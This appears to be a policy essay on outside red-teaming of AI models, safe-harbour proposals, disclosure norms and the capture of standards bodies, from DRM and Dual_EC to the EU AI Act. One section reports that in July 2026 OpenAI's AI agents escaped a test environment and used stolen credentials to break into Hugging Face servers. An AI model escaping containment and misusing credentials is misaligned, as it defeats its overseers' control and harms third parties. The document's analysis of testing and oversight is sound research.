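A person who buys a DVD has the disc, the player and the encryption at home. She can study them for years without the studio's knowledge, and she faces legal consequences only if someone finds out and sues. A person who tests a closed AI model sends text to a company's computers and gets text back, so the company can see what she is doing and stop her immediately by closing her account.

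The 2024 petitioners described three obstacles: accounts that a provider can revoke, limits on how many questions a user may send, and filters that block some inputs. Terms of service often forbid users to bypass these measures. OpenAI's terms, for example, bar customers from bypassing its rate limits or safety mitigations, but testing those mitigations requires trying to bypass them.

People who published embarrassing results have already lost their accounts. In late 2023 and early 2024, the film artist Reid Southen and the psychologist Gary Marcus showed that the image generator Midjourney would produce near-copies of frames from well-known films. Midjourney closed Southen's account, then closed a second one he opened to continue. He faced no lawsuit or section 1201 claim and could still publish what he had, but he needed an account to find out more.

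Limited access also lowers the quality of what outsiders can learn. A researcher with only a chat window cannot inspect a model's internal workings or its training data, and the company may update the model before anyone else can repeat a test. Models with published weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, are much easier to study because researchers can run them on their own equipment, but developers keep the weights of the most capable models private.

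Hacking law also remains a risk. The Justice Department announced in May 2022 that it would not bring charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for good-faith security research. Companies can still sue, however, and like the section 1201 exemption, the policy covers research on security but not on bias or dangerous advice.

### Proposals for a safe harbour

Since a contract is the main obstacle, the companies that write it could remove most of the problem themselves. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor, Klyman and colleagues (2024) asked them to make two promises. One is a legal safe harbour, under which a company would not sue a researcher who tests in good faith and follows the company's rules for reporting faults. W3C members refused a similar covenant, but under this proposal each company would make its own promise.

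The other is a technical safe harbour, under which the company would not suspend such a researcher's account. This is harder to administer, because a company's automated systems may be unable to distinguish a researcher asking for bomb-making instructions from a person who wants to build a bomb. The paper proposed that companies let universities or another independent organisation vouch for researchers in advance, or at least give suspended researchers an impartial appeal. More than 300 people signed an open letter supporting the idea. In response to an early draft, OpenAI extended its promise to security researchers to cover research on model vulnerabilities and academic safety research.

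An AI company has a fair objection to letting others decide who keeps an account. If a university vouches for the wrong person, the company takes the blame for what its model helped that person do. The proposal only partly answers this objection. A safe harbour can exclude anyone who publishes harmful material or ignores the reporting rules, but by then the person already has the model's answer. The safe harbour's terms would also have to specify whether a test that goes beyond the permitted scope loses all protection or only protection for the part outside that scope. Companies and researchers have opposite interests on this.

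In 2025, a group that again included Longpre and Klyman published *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, which addressed what should happen after a tester finds a flaw. It proposed a standard reporting form similar to those software security researchers already use, disclosure programmes that accept all kinds of flaws, including ones unrelated to security, and a coordination centre to pass reports to every developer affected. The centre matters because a prompt that defeats one company's safeguards often defeats another's. A researcher who finds one may now have to report it separately to several companies, each with its own rules, and some companies may have no channel for receiving it.

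Companies now offer outside researchers more than they did in 2023, mostly through bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting faults. In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to attack a new set of filters on its Claude model. It reported that 339 people took part over about a week, that four got past all eight levels and that it paid out $55,000. This was more open than the record industry's watermark challenge of 2000, where a winner had to give up the right to discuss the findings. But Anthropic still chose the question, the period and the rules. A company learns from a bounty about faults in the parts it chose to have tested, and a researcher with a different question still needs permission or risks losing her account.

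### The OpenAI dismissals of October 2026

In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. OpenAI then brought in METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR published a detailed report in late August.

In October OpenAI dismissed three of its safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) gives both accounts. Korbak says the company told him it fired him for how he had communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring. The three wrote that Balesni had carefully removed sensitive details before sharing material, and he believes OpenAI fired them for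 putting safety above its near-term interests. They also fear the dismissals have made colleagues less willing to disagree openly.

OpenAI says an investigation found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It did not say which information or which policy. A company that has just had a security failure has good reason to control what information it shares, including with evaluators, whose inboxes could leak. The public facts don't settle who is right. Even on OpenAI's account, the case exposes a weakness in arrangements with invited evaluators. METR could publish a report, but it relied on OpenAI employees to explain what had happened, and OpenAI alone decided whether an employee had told METR too much.

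### Findings that are dangerous to publish

The record industry wanted Felten's paper withdrawn partly because it would harm a product on sale. A broken watermark costs a label some sales, but if a tester publishes a prompt that makes an AI model explain how to culture a dangerous virus, someone could use it to kill people. Some of the secrecy that AI companies ask for is therefore easier to justify than anything DRM licensors asked for.

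Coordinated disclosure is a long-standing compromise in software security. The finder of a flaw reports it privately, the maker gets a fixed time to repair it, and then the finder may publish. The CERT Coordination Center, a clearing house for such reports, normally allows 45 days, and Google's Project Zero team allows 90. The deadline is essential because without it a company could keep a flaw secret indefinitely.

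DRM researchers have used this method too. In 2012 Green found flaws in the handshake of a redesigned version of HDCP. He took down a blog post about them for about three weeks while the affected companies investigated, then restored it.

Coordinated disclosure works less well for AI because it assumes that the maker can repair the flaw, and a developer can often block one harmful prompt without removing the tendency behind it. A company can change a model on its own servers overnight, but it cannot recall a model whose weights people have already downloaded, so publishing full details of a flaw in such a model is unsafe however long researchers wait.

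In the DRM cases, keys could stay secret for a while, but design flaws did not once outsiders looked for them. HDCP's master key stayed secret for about nine years after the attack on it became public, perhaps because few people cared to extract keys from forty devices. CSS's secret method became public in 1999, and a second team found HDCP's weakness within months of Ferguson's decision not to publish. Keeping a flaw's existence secret mainly kept customers uninformed, as it did with the Sony BMG discs.

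For AI, that supports withholding a dangerous prompt or a model's dangerous answer for as long as it remains dangerous. It gives little support for withholding the fact that a safeguard failed, how often it failed or whether the developer has fixed it. A tester can publish all of that without revealing the prompt or the answer, provided that she doesn't lose her contract or her account for trying.

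## Rules that limited capture in other standards, 1979 to 2020

AI companies decide which outsiders may test their models because no rule requires them to share that decision. Some standards bodies have imposed similar rules on their members, covering patents, voting and publishing their reasoning. Companies can often choose which body to take their technology to, so it is unclear why they would choose one with strict rules.

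### Why a company might choose a strict body

Lerner and Tirole (2006), in *A Model of Forum Shopping, with Special Reference to Standard Setting Organizations*, explain a company's choice of standards body by users' trust. A company that sponsors a technology needs users, such as device makers, to adopt it. Users cannot fully judge its quality themselves, so they rely on a body that has examined it. If that body approves almost anything, users learn little from its approval. A tougher body is more likely to refuse, but users believe it when it approves.

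In the simplest version of the model, a user gains *a* + *b* + *c* from adopting the technology. Here *a* is its known attraction compared with the alternatives, *b* is its hidden quality, which only the standards body discovers, and *c* is the value of any concession the sponsor makes, such as a free patent licence. Users adopt if they expect this total to be above zero. The body endorses the technology if *a* + *b* + *c* + *απ* is at least zero, where *π* is the sponsor's profit and *α* is the weight the body gives that profit. Bodies friendlier to sponsors have a higher *α*.

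In a small example, three bodies with fixed thresholds replace that formula, and hidden quality is equally likely to be −6, −2, +2 or +6.

| Body | Endorses if hidden quality is | Chance of endorsement | Average hidden quality if endorsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | −2 or better | 75% | +2 |
| Moderate | +2 or better | 50% | +4 |
| Strict | +6 | 25% | +6 |

A sponsor whose technology has a known attraction of −1 goes to the lenient body, because its endorsement adds 2, so users expect +1 and adopt. If the attraction is −3, the same endorsement would leave users expecting −1, and they would not adopt. That sponsor can go to the moderate body, whose endorsement would lead users to expect +1, but the chance of approval falls to 50 per cent. Or it can offer users a concession worth 2 and go to the lenient body, which is more profitable if the concession costs less than a third of its profit.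 Each sponsor picks the most lenient body that users will still trust, and a weaker technology needs a tougher body or a bigger concession.

This fits the DRM cases quite well. The film studios had something that player makers needed, so they could insist on a body that favored them. The record labels would have had to offer device makers far more than they did to get the same.

When the lenient body endorses the technology at −1, its hidden quality is −2 a third of the time, and users then lose 3. They adopt it anyway because they gain on average. The model also leaves out harm to people who are affected by the technology but don't use it, which is a large part of the worry about frontier AI. Lerner and Tirole's conclusion that regulation cannot improve on private choices for mildly attractive standards therefore doesn't account for that harm.

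### What the data show

Chiao, Lerner and Tirole (2006), in *The Rules of Standard Setting Organizations*, tested the model on 59 bodies, most of them in electronics, telecommunications and information technology. They scored each body's closeness to sponsors from zero to four. A body got one point each for being a special interest group, admitting only companies, deciding by simple majority and being founded after 1995. They also scored the concessions each body demanded, from zero to two.

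Bodies closer to sponsors tended to demand less of them (the two scores had a correlation of −0.53). Bodies that required free patent licences averaged 0.6 on closeness to sponsors, against 1.6 for the others. Those that made members accept binding dispute resolution averaged 0.4, also against 1.6 for the others. But each comparison depends on a handful of organisations, because only 9 per cent of the sample required free licences and only 9 per cent required binding dispute resolution. Most bodies (63 per cent) asked only for "reasonable and non-discriminatory" terms, which their rules typically left undefined.

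The pattern was much clearer in fields with many competing bodies. This agrees with an extension of the model, in which a friendly body with few rivals may have to demand large concessions to reassure users, while a strict one may ask for less to attract strong technologies. If one body came to dominate AI safety standards, the general pattern would be a poor guide to its rules.

Chiao and colleagues could sample only bodies that still existed, and they recorded written rules, which members may not have followed. The correlation also doesn't show that strict rules make sponsors behave better. In the model, sponsors with weak technologies go to strict bodies because they have to. Tightening one body's rules might send the strongest companies elsewhere.

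Open participation is another common proposal. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's core standards, is about as open as any standards body. It has no formal membership, and anyone may join its mailing lists and meetings (Mueller and Yoo, *Taking Standards Seriously*, 2025). The chair of each working group decides whether a proposal has "rough consensus", meaning support from well over half the active participants.

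Simcoe (2010), in *Standard Setting Committees*, studied what happened at the IETF as companies' share of participants rose from about half in 1993 to over 80 per cent in 2001. Simcoe measured how long each of 2,601 drafts submitted between 1993 and 2003 took. A simple comparison over time would mislead, because the technology was also becoming more complicated. Simcoe therefore used documents that the IETF publishes as information only as a control group. They go through the same procedure and often come from the same working groups, but companies have little reason to fight over them.

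Each extra percentage point of company participation added about 7.8 days to the time a standard took, compared with the control documents. Over the whole period, that added up to nearly eight months, on an average of a little over two years. Estimates from other statistical methods ranged from 5.4 to 12.3 days. The effect was largest for standards close to the applications people use, where companies had products at stake.

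These figures measure delay, and Simcoe does not conclude that users were worse off, since a slower process may produce a better standard. They do suggest that when commercial interests conflicted, companies argued for longer because they couldn't outvote the objectors. SDMI's near-unanimity rule had a similar effect, except that its members never resolved their disagreements. Simcoe thinks the wish for speed may explain why companies increasingly set up consortia with a few large firms in charge. DRM's licensing bodies were of this type.

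Mueller and Yoo favour private AI standards over traditional regulation. They accept that industry can capture such standards but argue that good institutional design can manage the problem. Whether they are right depends on how particular rules have performed.

### Liability for misusing a committee

The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) writes a boiler code that 46 states had adopted by 1982. The code requires a device that cuts off the fuel when the water in a boiler falls too low. McDonnell & Miller had dominated the market for these devices for decades when a smaller company, Hydrolevel, began selling one with a short time delay. In early 1971 Hydrolevel won an important customer, Brooklyn Union Gas.

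John James, a vice president of McDonnell & Miller, was also vice chairman of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted this part of the code. According to the US Supreme Court's opinion in *American Soc'y of Mechanical Eng'rs v. Hydrolevel Corp* (1982), James and the subcommittee's chairman, T. R. Hardin, helped to draft a letter asking ASME whether a device with a time delay met the code. ASME's staff passed the letter to Hardin, who wrote the reply. The reply, on ASME's letterhead, in effect declared Hydrolevel's product unsafe, and McDonnell & Miller's salesmen passed the message on to customers.

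After Hydrolevel complained, ASME wrote in June 1972 that the code did not prohibit time delays, but customers still resisted the product. An ASME investigation found that all its officials had acted properly. James's part became public only in 1975, when he testified to a Senate subcommittee. A 1973 internal company recommendation praised his skill in influencing the bodies that wrote such codes and called this "a planned strategy".

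The Supreme Court held ASME liable under antitrust law for what its volunteers had done in its name, although they had not acted for its benefit. The majority reasoned that only ASME could supervise all its committees, and that it would have a reason to avoid learning what they did if it were liable only for conduct it had approved. Three dissenting justices feared that such liability could cripple a non-profit organisation that received 20,000 to 30,000 questions a year about the boiler code alone. The trial court had ordered ASME to pay about $7.5 million, but an appeal court sent that amount back for recalculation. The two companies whose executives had planned the letter had settled for $725,000 and $75,000.

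There is some evidence that the lawsuit worked as a deterrent. ASME began publishing its answers to technical questions, and reviewing them before publication revealed errors in a few cases. The lawsuit did little for Hydrolevel, which before the trial had sold for salvage value everything except its legal claim.

The second case concerned the National Electrical Code, which the National Fire Protection Association (NFPA) writes and many states and cities adopt as law. The code allowed steel conduit, the tubing that protects electrical wires, and in 1980 a maker of plastic conduit asked the NFPA to allow plastic too. An expert panel approved the proposal, which then needed a simple majority of the members at the annual meeting.

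Steel companies and their sales agents signed up new members of the National Fire Protection Association solely to vote against a proposal to allow plastic conduit in its National Electrical Code. The largest producer, Allied Tube, recruited 155 people, including the wife of a sales director, and group leaders directed the recruits with walkie-talkies and hand signals. The proposal lost by 394 votes to 390. No one had broken the association's rules, but a majority of the US Supreme Court held in *Allied Tube v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988) that this did not protect Allied Tube, because an association cannot excuse its members' anticompetitive conduct by adopting rules that fail to prevent it. Lobbying a legislature would have been immune from antitrust law, but the Court refused to treat a private association as a legislature merely because governments routinely adopt its code.

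The NFPA has since limited voting to people who have been members for at least 180 days before the meeting, according to Cabling Installation & Maintenance's *What happens in Vegas stays in Vegas…(well, not this time)*. This stops a company from packing a meeting with new members at short notice, though it can still plan further ahead. A standards body can also cite liability to justify central control. In an appeal over the electrical code, the NFPA's representative defended its council's authority over the expert panels as a means of policing the process "as the antitrust laws require", according to EC&M's *NEC survives ANSI appeal*.

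Antitrust law also applied to the DRM bodies, but it helped outsiders much less. When RealNetworks argued that the DVD licence was a cartel, Judge Patel reasoned that the company's losses came from its own decision to sell a product that was probably illegal under section 1201. Hydrolevel, by contrast, could sue over a lawful device. An AI developer shut out by a safety standard would be more like Hydrolevel.

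In both the conduit and boiler cases, a competitor lost sales and had a reason to sue. If a whole industry agrees on a weak safety standard, no competitor loses sales this way, and the people at risk may not know about the agreement. Antitrust law can apply to an agreement like this. In 1969 the Justice Department accused American carmakers of conspiring to hold back pollution-control equipment, and the companies settled without admitting guilt. But such cases are rare, and the government brought this one about 15 years after the alleged conspiracy began.

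In 2004 Congress also reduced the antitrust threat by letting standards bodies register for the same protection from triple damages that SDMI had sought in 1999.

### The one-third rule

The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) accredits organisations that write American standards. Its benchmark is that no single interest category should hold more than a third of the seats on a committee writing a safety standard, or a majority on other committees. ANSI also requires consensus, which it defines as "more than a simple majority, but not necessarily unanimity", and requires committees to consider every objection.

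Limiting each interest category to a third of the seats is useful if a committee passes standards by a two-thirds vote. On a committee of twelve, eight votes pass a standard, so a group needs five seats, more than a third, to block one. But each standards organisation defines its own interest categories.

A twelve-seat committee writing a safety test for AI models might have four members from developers of frontier models, three from companies that build products on those models, and two from cloud providers that have invested in the developers. The other three might be a testing firm that the developers pay, a university researcher and a consumer group.

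| How the organisation defines the categories | Largest category | Within one-third? |
|---|---|---|
| By role: developers 4, business users 3, cloud providers 2, general interest 3 | 4 of 12 | Yes |
| By financial ties: developers, their investors and their paid tester 7, business users 3, independent 2 | 7 of 12 | No |

The committee has the same members in both rows. It is balanced under the first definition, but the seven members with financial ties to the developers could block any test they disliked, and they would need only one more vote to pass a weak one. To satisfy the second definition, the organisation would have to replace three of them. The definition therefore matters more than the limit, and anyone judging such a committee needs to know who pays its members.

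The studios held five of the twelve seats on the board of the DVD Copy Control Association, a share that would have passed ANSI's test for ordinary standards but failed its test for safety standards. If the electronics and computer companies had been counted as one category of device makers, that category would have had six seats, which is still not a majority. With the companies counted either way, the board could have passed the ordinary test with no seats for the people who bought discs.

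Good evidence that balance rules reduce capture is hard to find. In both antitrust cases the manipulators bypassed a committee vote. Hardin answered the letter alone, and the steel companies went to the general meeting after losing in the expert panel. A balance rule covers only the decisions that a balanced group makes, so it needs to extend to interpretations and appeals. It also works only if consumer groups and academics can afford to attend, which European law tries to ensure by funding some of them.

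### The web's royalty-free patent rule

In August 2001 the W3C published a draft patent policy that would have let some working groups produce standards requiring implementers to pay "reasonable and non-discriminatory" royalties. These might be a minor cost to a large company, but a volunteer who gives away a browser has no sales revenue to pay them with and cannot count how many people copy the program.

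Few people outside the W3C noticed until shortly before the deadline for comments at the end of September. Then well over a thousand messages arrived, most of them hostile. The W3C extended the deadline and added representatives of the open-source community to the group writing the policy. Some of the W3C's corporate members, including Hewlett-Packard, also opposed royalties. In 2002 the group published a new draft based on free licensing, and the final policy took effect in February 2004.

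Under this policy, a company that joins a working group must license free of charge any of its patents that are essential to the resulting standard. It may exclude a particular patent, but only by a deadline early in the process, while the group can still design around it. If a problem patent remains, a special advisory group looks for a solution. A 2020 revision extended companies' commitments to some drafts.

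This is probably the clearest case of public comment changing a standards body's rules, but the conditions were favourable. The web had been built on free standards, some powerful members wanted to keep it that way, and Tim Berners-Lee, the web's inventor, had the final decision. Years later, many members of the public also objected to Encrypted Media Extensions, but the most influential members of the standards body supported them.

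The rule has drawbacks too, much as the forum-shopping model would suggest. Companies with valuable video patents had developed the popular H.264 format in other standards bodies, which allowed royalties. When the W3C was preparing its standard for video on web pages, some browser makers would not pay for H.264 and others would not adopt a free alternative. They could not agree on a common format, and in 2009 the editor removed the requirement for one from the draft.

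The bodies that licensed DVD and Blu-ray encryption had no comparable royalty-free rule, but free patents alone would not have opened those systems. Encrypted Media Extensions was covered by the W3C's royalty-free policy, but new browsers still needed a private agreement to get the decryption module. A royalty-free rule removes one way of charging outsiders for access, but companies can still use another.

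### AES and Dual_EC at the same agency

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran two very different processes for choosing cryptography. In January 1997 it announced a competition to replace the government's ageing encryption standard. Anyone in the world could enter, but entrants had to publish their designs in full and agree to give up royalties if they won.

NIST accepted 15 candidates for the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) in August 1998 and invited everyone, including the rival teams, to attack them. Cryptographers at the first conference found a serious weakness in Deutsche Telekom's entry the day it was presented. NIST reduced the field to five in 1999, held two more conferences and published its reasons at each stage. In October 2000 it chose Rijndael, by the Belgians Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen, which had also won an informal poll at the last conference.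 Rijndael became the standard in 2001, and nobody has found a practical way to break it. AACS later used it for Blu-ray discs.

Entrants in the AES competition had the skill and motive to find faults in each other's work, and the candidates were open to attack for about two years. DRM designs did not get this kind of scrutiny before companies put them into products. SDMI held a public challenge that lasted three weeks, but it withheld the designs.

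The other process produced Dual_EC_DRBG, a method of generating the random numbers that computers need to make keys. The National Security Agency (NSA), which protects American communications and breaks foreign ones, supplied the design. NIST published it in 2006 as one of four approved generators.

Dual_EC uses two fixed points, *P* and *Q*, on an elliptic curve. Multiplying a point on the curve by a number is easy, but recovering the number from the result is practically impossible. At each step, the generator holds a secret number *s*, outputs most of the digits of *sQ*, and uses *sP* to calculate its next secret number.

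If whoever chose the points knows a number *d* for which *P* = *dQ*, they can recover *sQ* from an output by trying the roughly 65,000 possibilities for the missing digits. Multiplying *sQ* by *d* gives *dsQ*, which equals *sP*. They then have the generator's next secret number and can predict everything it will produce, including other people's keys.

The design was public, so outsiders could find this weakness. Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, both at Microsoft, presented it at a cryptography conference in August 2007. Ferguson was the Dutch cryptographer who had withheld his HDCP findings in 2001, but this time no law discouraged him from publishing. NIST nevertheless left the generator in its standard. In September 2013 newspapers reported, based on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that the NSA had worked to weaken encryption standards. NIST then advised people to stop using Dual_EC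 and removed it from a new draft in 2014. Nobody outside the NSA has proved that the agency kept *d*, but the danger was real, because intruders had replaced the *Q* in the version of Dual_EC used by Juniper, a maker of network equipment, with one of their own.

NIST's outside advisory committee reviewed the affair in 2014 with a panel of experts that included Edward Felten, who had led the team that broke SDMI's watermarks. Records from the review show that a NIST cryptographer had asked in 2004 where *Q* came from and had learned that the NSA did not want the question discussed publicly. The committee concluded that NIST had relied too much on the NSA. It recommended hiring more cryptographers, involving outside experts more and using open competitions where possible. It said NIST could still ask the NSA for advice but had to be able to evaluate and reject it.

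The comparison is fairer than most because NIST ran both processes, but it covers only two cases, and many more cryptographers wanted to work on a new worldwide cipher than to check one of four random number generators. NIST also invited public comment on Dual_EC, so publication and a comment period were not enough to prevent capture. For six years after Shumow and Ferguson's talk, nobody had to answer them publicly. An AI standards body could easily have the same weakness if its staff depended on developers for technical expertise as NIST depended on the NSA.

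### Industry inspectors with a regulator behind them

In March 1979 a reactor at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania partly melted down. That December American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to set standards for running plants and to inspect them. Utility executives knew that an accident at any plant could close their own, so they had a strong reason to care about safety at one another's plants.

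INPO sends teams of experienced operators to each plant about every two years and rates it. It does not publish the ratings, but chief executives learn how their plants compare with others, and the industry's insurer charges higher premiums for poorly rated plants. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) backs up INPO's oversight and can shut a plant down.

That power mattered at Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania whose management INPO had criticised for years without much effect. In March 1987 the NRC closed the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO's president then wrote a scathing assessment to the utility's board, and the utility's two top executives left in 1988. Pressure from other companies succeeded once the regulator had shown it was willing to act.

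A typical American reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year in 1980 and fewer than one a year by the 2000s. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, but the NRC also tightened its rules after 1979 and operators gained experience, so INPO's share is hard to separate. INPO also missed problems, including one at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where workers found in 2002 that acid had eaten almost completely through the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Because INPO keeps its ratings secret, the public cannot check whether it is too easy on its members.

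Aviation has focused on getting people to report their mistakes. In 1975 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting scheme, but pilots were reluctant to report themselves to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA, which has no power over pilots, took over collecting the reports in 1976. It removes identifying details before sharing the reports. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can normally avoid a penalty, although the protection does not cover crimes or accidents. Airlines added their own programmes from 1997, in which a committee with members from the company, the FAA and usually the pilots' union decides what to do about each report.

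*Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) draws lessons from both industries and argues that voluntary initiatives can play an important part in making frontier AI safer. *Repurposing the Wheel* (Narayanan, Seymour and colleagues, 2023) recommends that professional organisations collect anonymised reports of AI risks and protect whistleblowers. The DRM bodies had nothing similar, and no public regulator supervised their licences.

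Aviation also shows that the results of delegation depend heavily on which task the regulator hands over. The FAA lets employees of aircraft makers certify parts of their own companies' designs on its behalf. After two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, a House committee reported in 2020 that this arrangement had created conflicts of interest and weakened the FAA's oversight. The reporting programmes give the regulator information it would otherwise lack, whereas delegated certification lets company staff make decisions on the regulator's behalf.

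Nuclear power and aviation are also the successes that people remember. After the 1984 gas leak in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands of people, the American chemical industry adopted a safety and environmental programme called Responsible Care. In a study published in 2000, Andrew King and Michael Lenox compared chemical companies' emissions and found that members were improving more slowly than companies that had not joined. An AI company looking for a precedent could cite either INPO or Responsible Care. The chemical companies also had a recent disaster to motivate them, but at first their programme had no outside inspections and no real penalties for companies that fell short.

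## 2021 to 2026: who writes AI standards in formal bodies and company consortia

Under the EU's AI Act, a public authority oversees industry standards, as in American nuclear power. The Act entered into force in August 2024 and sets general duties for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring, law enforcement or critical infrastructure. Private standards bodies write the technical detail, and the European Commission decides whether to accept it.

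### How a private standard gains legal force in Europe

The Act requires, for example, that the risk remaining after a company's precautions be "acceptable", but it does not specify how much risk is acceptable. In May 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations made up of national standards bodies, to fill such gaps with harmonised standards on ten subjects, including risk management, human oversight and cybersecurity. They gave the work to JTC 21, the joint committee on AI they had set up in June 2021.

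Experts in the committee's working groups draft each standard. The national bodies then invite public comments, a stage known as the enquiry, and normally hold a formal vote. The Commission checks the standard against the Act and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows the standard is then legally presumed to meet the duties the standard covers. A company may prove compliance in another way, but it takes on more legal risk. For most high-risk systems, the company assesses its own compliance.

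Earlier harmonised standards dealt with matters such as the flammability of toys, but the Act's standards must also protect fundamental rights, including the right not to suffer discrimination. *Standardised bias?*, an academic article on the Act's treatment of biased data, describes this as outsourcing difficult questions of value to standards bodies. Galvagna (2023) had already warned in *Inclusive AI governance* that such bodies seem to lack the expertise and legitimacy to interpret rights.

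### Who sits on JTC 21

CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of participants, and their code of conduct forbids participants from naming one another without consent. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, therefore compiled its own list for *Bias baked in* (2025). It searched LinkedIn for people who mentioned the committee and added those whom other participants named, for a total of 143.

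| Whom they worked for | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Corporations | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society groups | 13 | 9% |
| Others | 29 | 20% |

Corporations and consultancies together made up 55 per cent. Nearly a quarter of the corporate representatives worked for American companies, including four each at Microsoft and IBM.

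The European Commission disputed this picture in February 2026 in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. It cited a March 2025 survey by JTC 21's own task group on inclusiveness, in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts.

Both results could be right. If consultants count as independent, industry's share of the Observatory's list falls to 38 per cent and everyone else becomes the majority. The American one-third rule depends on definitions in the same way. How consultants are classified matters because they do not have to name their clients, and insiders told the Observatory that large companies pay some of them to speak in countries where those companies have no office.

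Neither count is very reliable. The Observatory relied on what people chose to post online, and the Commission told it that more than 200 experts were involved. The survey depended on who answered, and its full results are on a platform that outsiders cannot access.

Some national committees publish membership lists, which are better evidence. These committees also matter more, because only national delegations vote on JTC 21's drafts. Industry held more than half the places on the British, French and Dutch committees. Two of the 89 British members came from civil society. A multinational can also join the committee of every country where it has a branch. One expert recalled that people from seven countries who gave much the same opinion turned out to have the same line manager.

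These figures show who can take part but not who decides. An officer of one national committee told the Observatory that about twenty people follow the work and at most five do the writing.

### What civil society groups receive

EU law gives four organisations a right to take part in standard-setting and funding to do so. They represent consumers (ANEC), trade unions (ETUC), environmental groups (ECOS) and small businesses (SBS). According to the Commission, the yearly grants average €1.37 million for ANEC, €833,000 for ECOS and €366,000 for ETUC, with €1.65 million for SBS. The total, about €4.2 million a year, covers their standards work in every industry, not just AI.

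Their experts have the same rights as anyone else in the working groups that draft the standards. In the full committee they are observers without a vote, but they can file formal opinions, which the national bodies see while voting (CEN-CENELEC, 2026). SBS leads the working group on the risk management and quality management standards, ETUC chairs the task group on inclusiveness, and ANEC has experts in every working group. None of the DRM bodies gave consumers a comparable role.

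The remaining obstacles are mostly practical. One non-profit expert waited nine months for access to documents, and experts usually pay their own travel costs. The four organisations have no automatic right to attend the international committee on AI, which supplies many of JTC 21's starting drafts. *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (Lewis, Lasek-Markey and colleagues, 2025) argues that adopting those drafts may further reduce the influence of weaker European participants.

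### The dispute over ISO/IEC 42001

International bodies had already published a standard for managing AI, ISO/IEC 42001, whose editor worked for Microsoft. According to the Observatory's sources, American technology companies pressed JTC 21 to adopt it as the European standard for quality management. Companies already following it worldwide would then have had little more to do in Europe.

In the international standard, "risk" means risk to the organisation, while in the Act it means risk to people's health, safety and rights. An expert who sat on both committees said the international definition would have let companies balance people's rights against their own profit. The Commission ruled the standard unsuitable, and JTC 21 wrote its own, EN 18286.

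The companies were in the majority and wrote the first draft, but they still lost, largely because a public authority had read the text and could reject it. The risk in this case was that the standard would be too weak to change what companies did, rather than too strict for their rivals to meet.

### Missed deadlines and a shortcut

The standards were due by August 2025, according to Adam Leon Smith, who writes a newsletter on the subject. The Commission blamed the delay on a shortage of technical expertise. The Observatory's sources said the dispute over ISO/IEC 42001 had delayed the work by more than a year. Some suspected large companies of deliberately causing delays because they preferred to work through the international bodies, but nobody has published evidence that settles this.

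In October 2025 the governing boards of CEN and CENELEC asked for a small group of already active experts to finish the six most delayed drafts, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). The working groups would then receive the drafts for final comments. A draft that did well at the enquiry would skip the formal vote, and any comments from the enquiry would wait for the next version of the standard.

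Leaders of several of the standards projects asked to return to the usual consensus process, according to MLex's *Leading EU AI standard-setters ask to reinstate consensus-driven process* (2025). They argued that using handpicked drafters broke the bodies' internal rules. The committee's chair responded with a plan that took some of these concerns into account, according to ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). Skipping the formal vote is hardest on groups without a vote, which can normally comment both at the enquiry and during the formal vote but can then object only at the enquiry.

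The delay also led the EU to postpone the Act's high-risk duties. These were due to apply from August 2026 for uses such as hiring, and from August 2027 for AI inside products that other safety laws already cover. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them until standards and other support were available. The EU amended the Act in July 2026, and the duties now start on 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, 16 months and a year later than planned (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026, *Regulating AI Agents*). Even if nobody slowed the work on purpose, a company that dislikes a duty now knows that a late standard can postpone it.

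EN 18286, on quality management, is the first harmonised standard for the EU AI Act. CEN and CENELEC adopted it in July 2026, and it took legal effect on 14 October, when the Commission's decision appeared in the Official Journal, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The standard on risk management, probably the most important of the set, is one of 35 documents that Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, listed in 2026 as still in development.

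### Paying to read the law

Standards bodies fund much of their work by selling the standards they write. This became harder to defend in 2016, when the EU Court of Justice treated harmonised standards as part of EU law. Two non-profits, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the European Commission for free copies of four toy safety standards, and the Commission refused.

The Court ruled for the groups on 5 March 2024. It found that because harmonised standards have legal effects, the public interest in seeing them overrides the standards bodies' commercial interests. The ruling did not abolish copyright in standards or require the bodies to post them online. People can apply to the Commission for access, and some national bodies have opened limited access themselves. In December 2024 the international bodies ISO and IEC sued the Commission over its decision to release their standards,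 according to ETUC (2025).

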